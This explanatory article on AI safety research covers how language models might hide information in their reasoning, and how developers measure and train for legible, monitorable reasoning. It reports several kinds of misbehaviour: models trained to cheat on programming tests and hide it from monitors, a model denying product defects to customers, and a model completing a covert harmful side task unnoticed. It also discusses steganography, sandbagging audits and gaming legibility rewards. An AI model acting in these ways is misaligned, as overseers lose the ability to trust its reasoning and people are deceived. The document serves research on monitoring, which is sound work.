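The sentinel is missing two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. A model that already interprets "Sun" as heads may more easily infer what "East" means. Counting missing words therefore can't replace measuring what the sentinel can do.

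When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels reason for longer, the gap for the Sun and Moon model shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out explicitly what the two words stood for. They also trained a paraphraser to rewrite the four-word model's reasoning so that an outsider could use it, without changing the original model's answer. This nearly removed the gap, while a paraphraser trained only to preserve the right answers did not. A paraphraser can thus decode such reasoning, but ordinary paraphrasing may leave it as obscure as before.

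The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. Another experiment scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the digits alone. The gap stayed near zero for predicting the answers to mathematics problems, because the digits were enough, but rose sharply for detecting remarks about being tested. An auditor who checks only the mathematics task would miss a signal that matters for detecting those remarks.

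A text with a gap of zero can still mislead people. In one experiment, a model was trained to summarize loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The model learned to write gloomy summaries for the English applicants and cheerful ones for the Welsh, without mentioning nationality. The untrained version of the model predicted the decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, at about 88%, so by this definition nothing was hidden. A person could probably predict the decisions too, but would mistake the tone for an honest judgement of the applicant's finances.

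In that experiment the normalized gap was −1, because the untrained model gained twice as much from the summary. It ended at the same accuracy, so it must have started lower. Comparing gains can therefore miss a real hidden signal, because a sentinel that does badly without the text has more room to improve, and its improvement can cancel the signal out. A sentinel that is bad at using the text causes the opposite error, producing a gap even when the text contains no code. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different ability. They also worry that a receiver could deliberately do badly on the audit, and that a hidden message might take effect only after the audit ends.

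### Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a version of the paraphrase test to check whether Claude Mythos Preview encodes information in features of its reasoning such as the choice between a bulleted and a numbered list, which the model might set at one point and read back later. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning in 9,000 mathematics transcripts from reinforcement learning (system card, section 4.4.1). It then trained two copies of Mythos Preview's base model to reason, one on the original reasoning and one on the paraphrases.

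In the simple test, a finished model might do worse with paraphrased reasoning just because the style is unfamiliar. Training a separate copy of the model on each version avoids this problem, because each copy learns the style it will use. If the original reasoning contained a useful code, the copy trained on it could learn the code and should solve more problems than the copy trained on the paraphrase.

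The two copies performed very similarly on an internal mathematics benchmark, with 16 attempts at each question. Anthropic concludes that anything the paraphraser removed did not meaningfully contribute to the model's performance, and that most of the information the model uses to reason about mathematics is probably understandable to people. The transcripts came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that had already been through most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects a code would emerge gradually, so it thinks the final version would give a similar result.

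Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues criticize this method, which Anthropic had used before. A paraphraser may drop real steps, or its text may be harder to learn from, and either would produce a difference without any code. These objections matter little here, because Anthropic found hardly any difference. It matters more that a code might survive paraphrase, or that the base model might not learn it from the examples, because in both cases the copies would score the same even though the original model used a code. The second possibility is realistic, since models in the work by Schulz and colleagues needed a lot of training to learn steganographic reasoning from correct examples. Planting a known code in some of the transcripts and checking whether the procedure detects it would show how large an effect the procedure can miss.

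The result also covers only mathematics without tools. Anthropic notes that a model without a code may still leave out information useful to a monitor. In another test from the same system card, Mythos Preview had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed during a long piece of work. It succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, more than any earlier Claude model, and its advantage at high reasoning budgets came from not mentioning the side task in its reasoning.

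### Training models to write legibly

Developers can also reward a model for writing legibly instead of testing its texts afterward. An early method was the prover-verifier game, proposed by Anil and colleagues in 2021, in which a prover writes a solution and a weaker verifier decides whether it is correct. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. They trained helpful provers to convince the verifier with correct solutions and deceptive provers to convince it with wrong ones, and repeatedly retrained the verifier on the results. Without the deceptive provers, a prover could earn its reward by finding phrases that fool the verifier. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful provers' solutions.

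A newer approach needs no verifier. It rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what can be predicted from the prompt. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues proved that some mutual information is necessary for reasoning to help a monitor, but not sufficient. In October 2026, their paper *Monitorability Is Trainable* turned this reward into a separate stage of training, with no reward for correct answers and no monitor.

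For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) × Σ π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where |o_i| is the length of the output and the sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning. Suppose there are four, and an output has probability 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the term in square brackets is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the output is equally probable after all four, the reasoning says nothing about which output will follow, and the reward is zero. To concentrate on the worst cases, the training gives no extra credit to reasoning that is already among the most informative.

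The model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "big" before one answer and "large" before another, which would make each answer easy for the model itself to predict. A second term therefore penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning from what they were before this training. It measures the change with the χ² divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. If "big" and "large" used to lead to the same answers, the term penalizes making them lead to different ones. This discourages new codes, but it would protect any code that the starting model already had.

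The method was tested on three models with damaged reasoning. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model previously trained to cheat on programming tasks by passing only the tests it could see, and to hide this from a monitor. The control model was rewarded for every token of reasoning until its reasoning was about as long as the cheating model's.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
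|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Rewarded for mutual information | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, but extra length clearly doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the gain in correct programs came from a change in the reasoning. The model from before the training also tended to write correct programs when given the new reasoning. This is in effect a test with a frozen reader, and it suggests that the new reasoning didn't depend on a code learned during this training.

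The second model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to deny product defects to customers. The training reduced outright denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations about defective products, and raised the share of deceptive replies that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to reason briefly and left out some of its steps. On difficult science questions, the training recovered 56.3% of the loss in an AI judge's score for completeness and clarity, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. The length reward did nearly as well with this model, so part of the benefit may come from writing more.

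The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a model would answer safely rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the reasoning got shorter. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to safe and unsafe answers.) Removing places where the reasoning copied the final answer hardly changed the results. But cutting the reasoning short on these safety tests affected the outcome no more than before, so the reasoning predicted the answer better without measurably influencing it more.

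### When the test becomes the target

Passing a test is evidence that a text is legible because legible texts pass more often than texts with a hidden signal. Suppose half the texts in a collection are legible, and 90% of those pass a paraphrase test, compared with 10% of the others. A text that passes then has a 90% chance of being legible. If the writer is then trained to pass, some texts may become legible, but in others the writer may move the signal from the choice of words to the choice of facts, which a paraphrase preserves. If half the texts are still legible but 80% of the others now pass, a text that passes has only a 53% chance of being legible. We therefore can't tell from a higher pass rate alone how many more texts are legible.

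Mutual information also became a less reliable gauge of how well a monitor was doing once it was part of the reward. In the earlier experiments by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, a model learned to program under a reward for fooling a monitor, and mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.84. When mutual information was added to the reward, the correlation was only 0.19. They see this as good news, since the reasoning stayed informative even though the model was rewarded for fooling the monitor. A correlation also tends to weaken when one of the two quantities is held at a high level. Even so, mutual information could no longer be relied on to track the monitor's performance. They also report that the model can learn to exploit errors in the estimate, and they found anecdotal signs that the reward can encourage steganography, because the model itself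 estimates how informative its reasoning is. They suggest using an external model instead.

The choice of measure can matter even without such gaming. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trained models with three methods, one of which directly rewarded reasoning that helped a monitor. The paper's two measures of success generally improved, but they could lead to different conclusions on individual tasks.

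The usual precaution is to train on one test and keep others for evaluation. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, for example, trained on mutual information and then checked the results with monitors, probes and truncated reasoning. The separation is never perfect, because optimizing for one test can also affect what the others measure. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model trained only to give safe-looking answers may also learn to make its reasoning look safe, both because the habit generalizes from answers to reasoning and because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A developer who runs a held-out test on successive versions of a model and releases the first that passes is also optimizing against that test.
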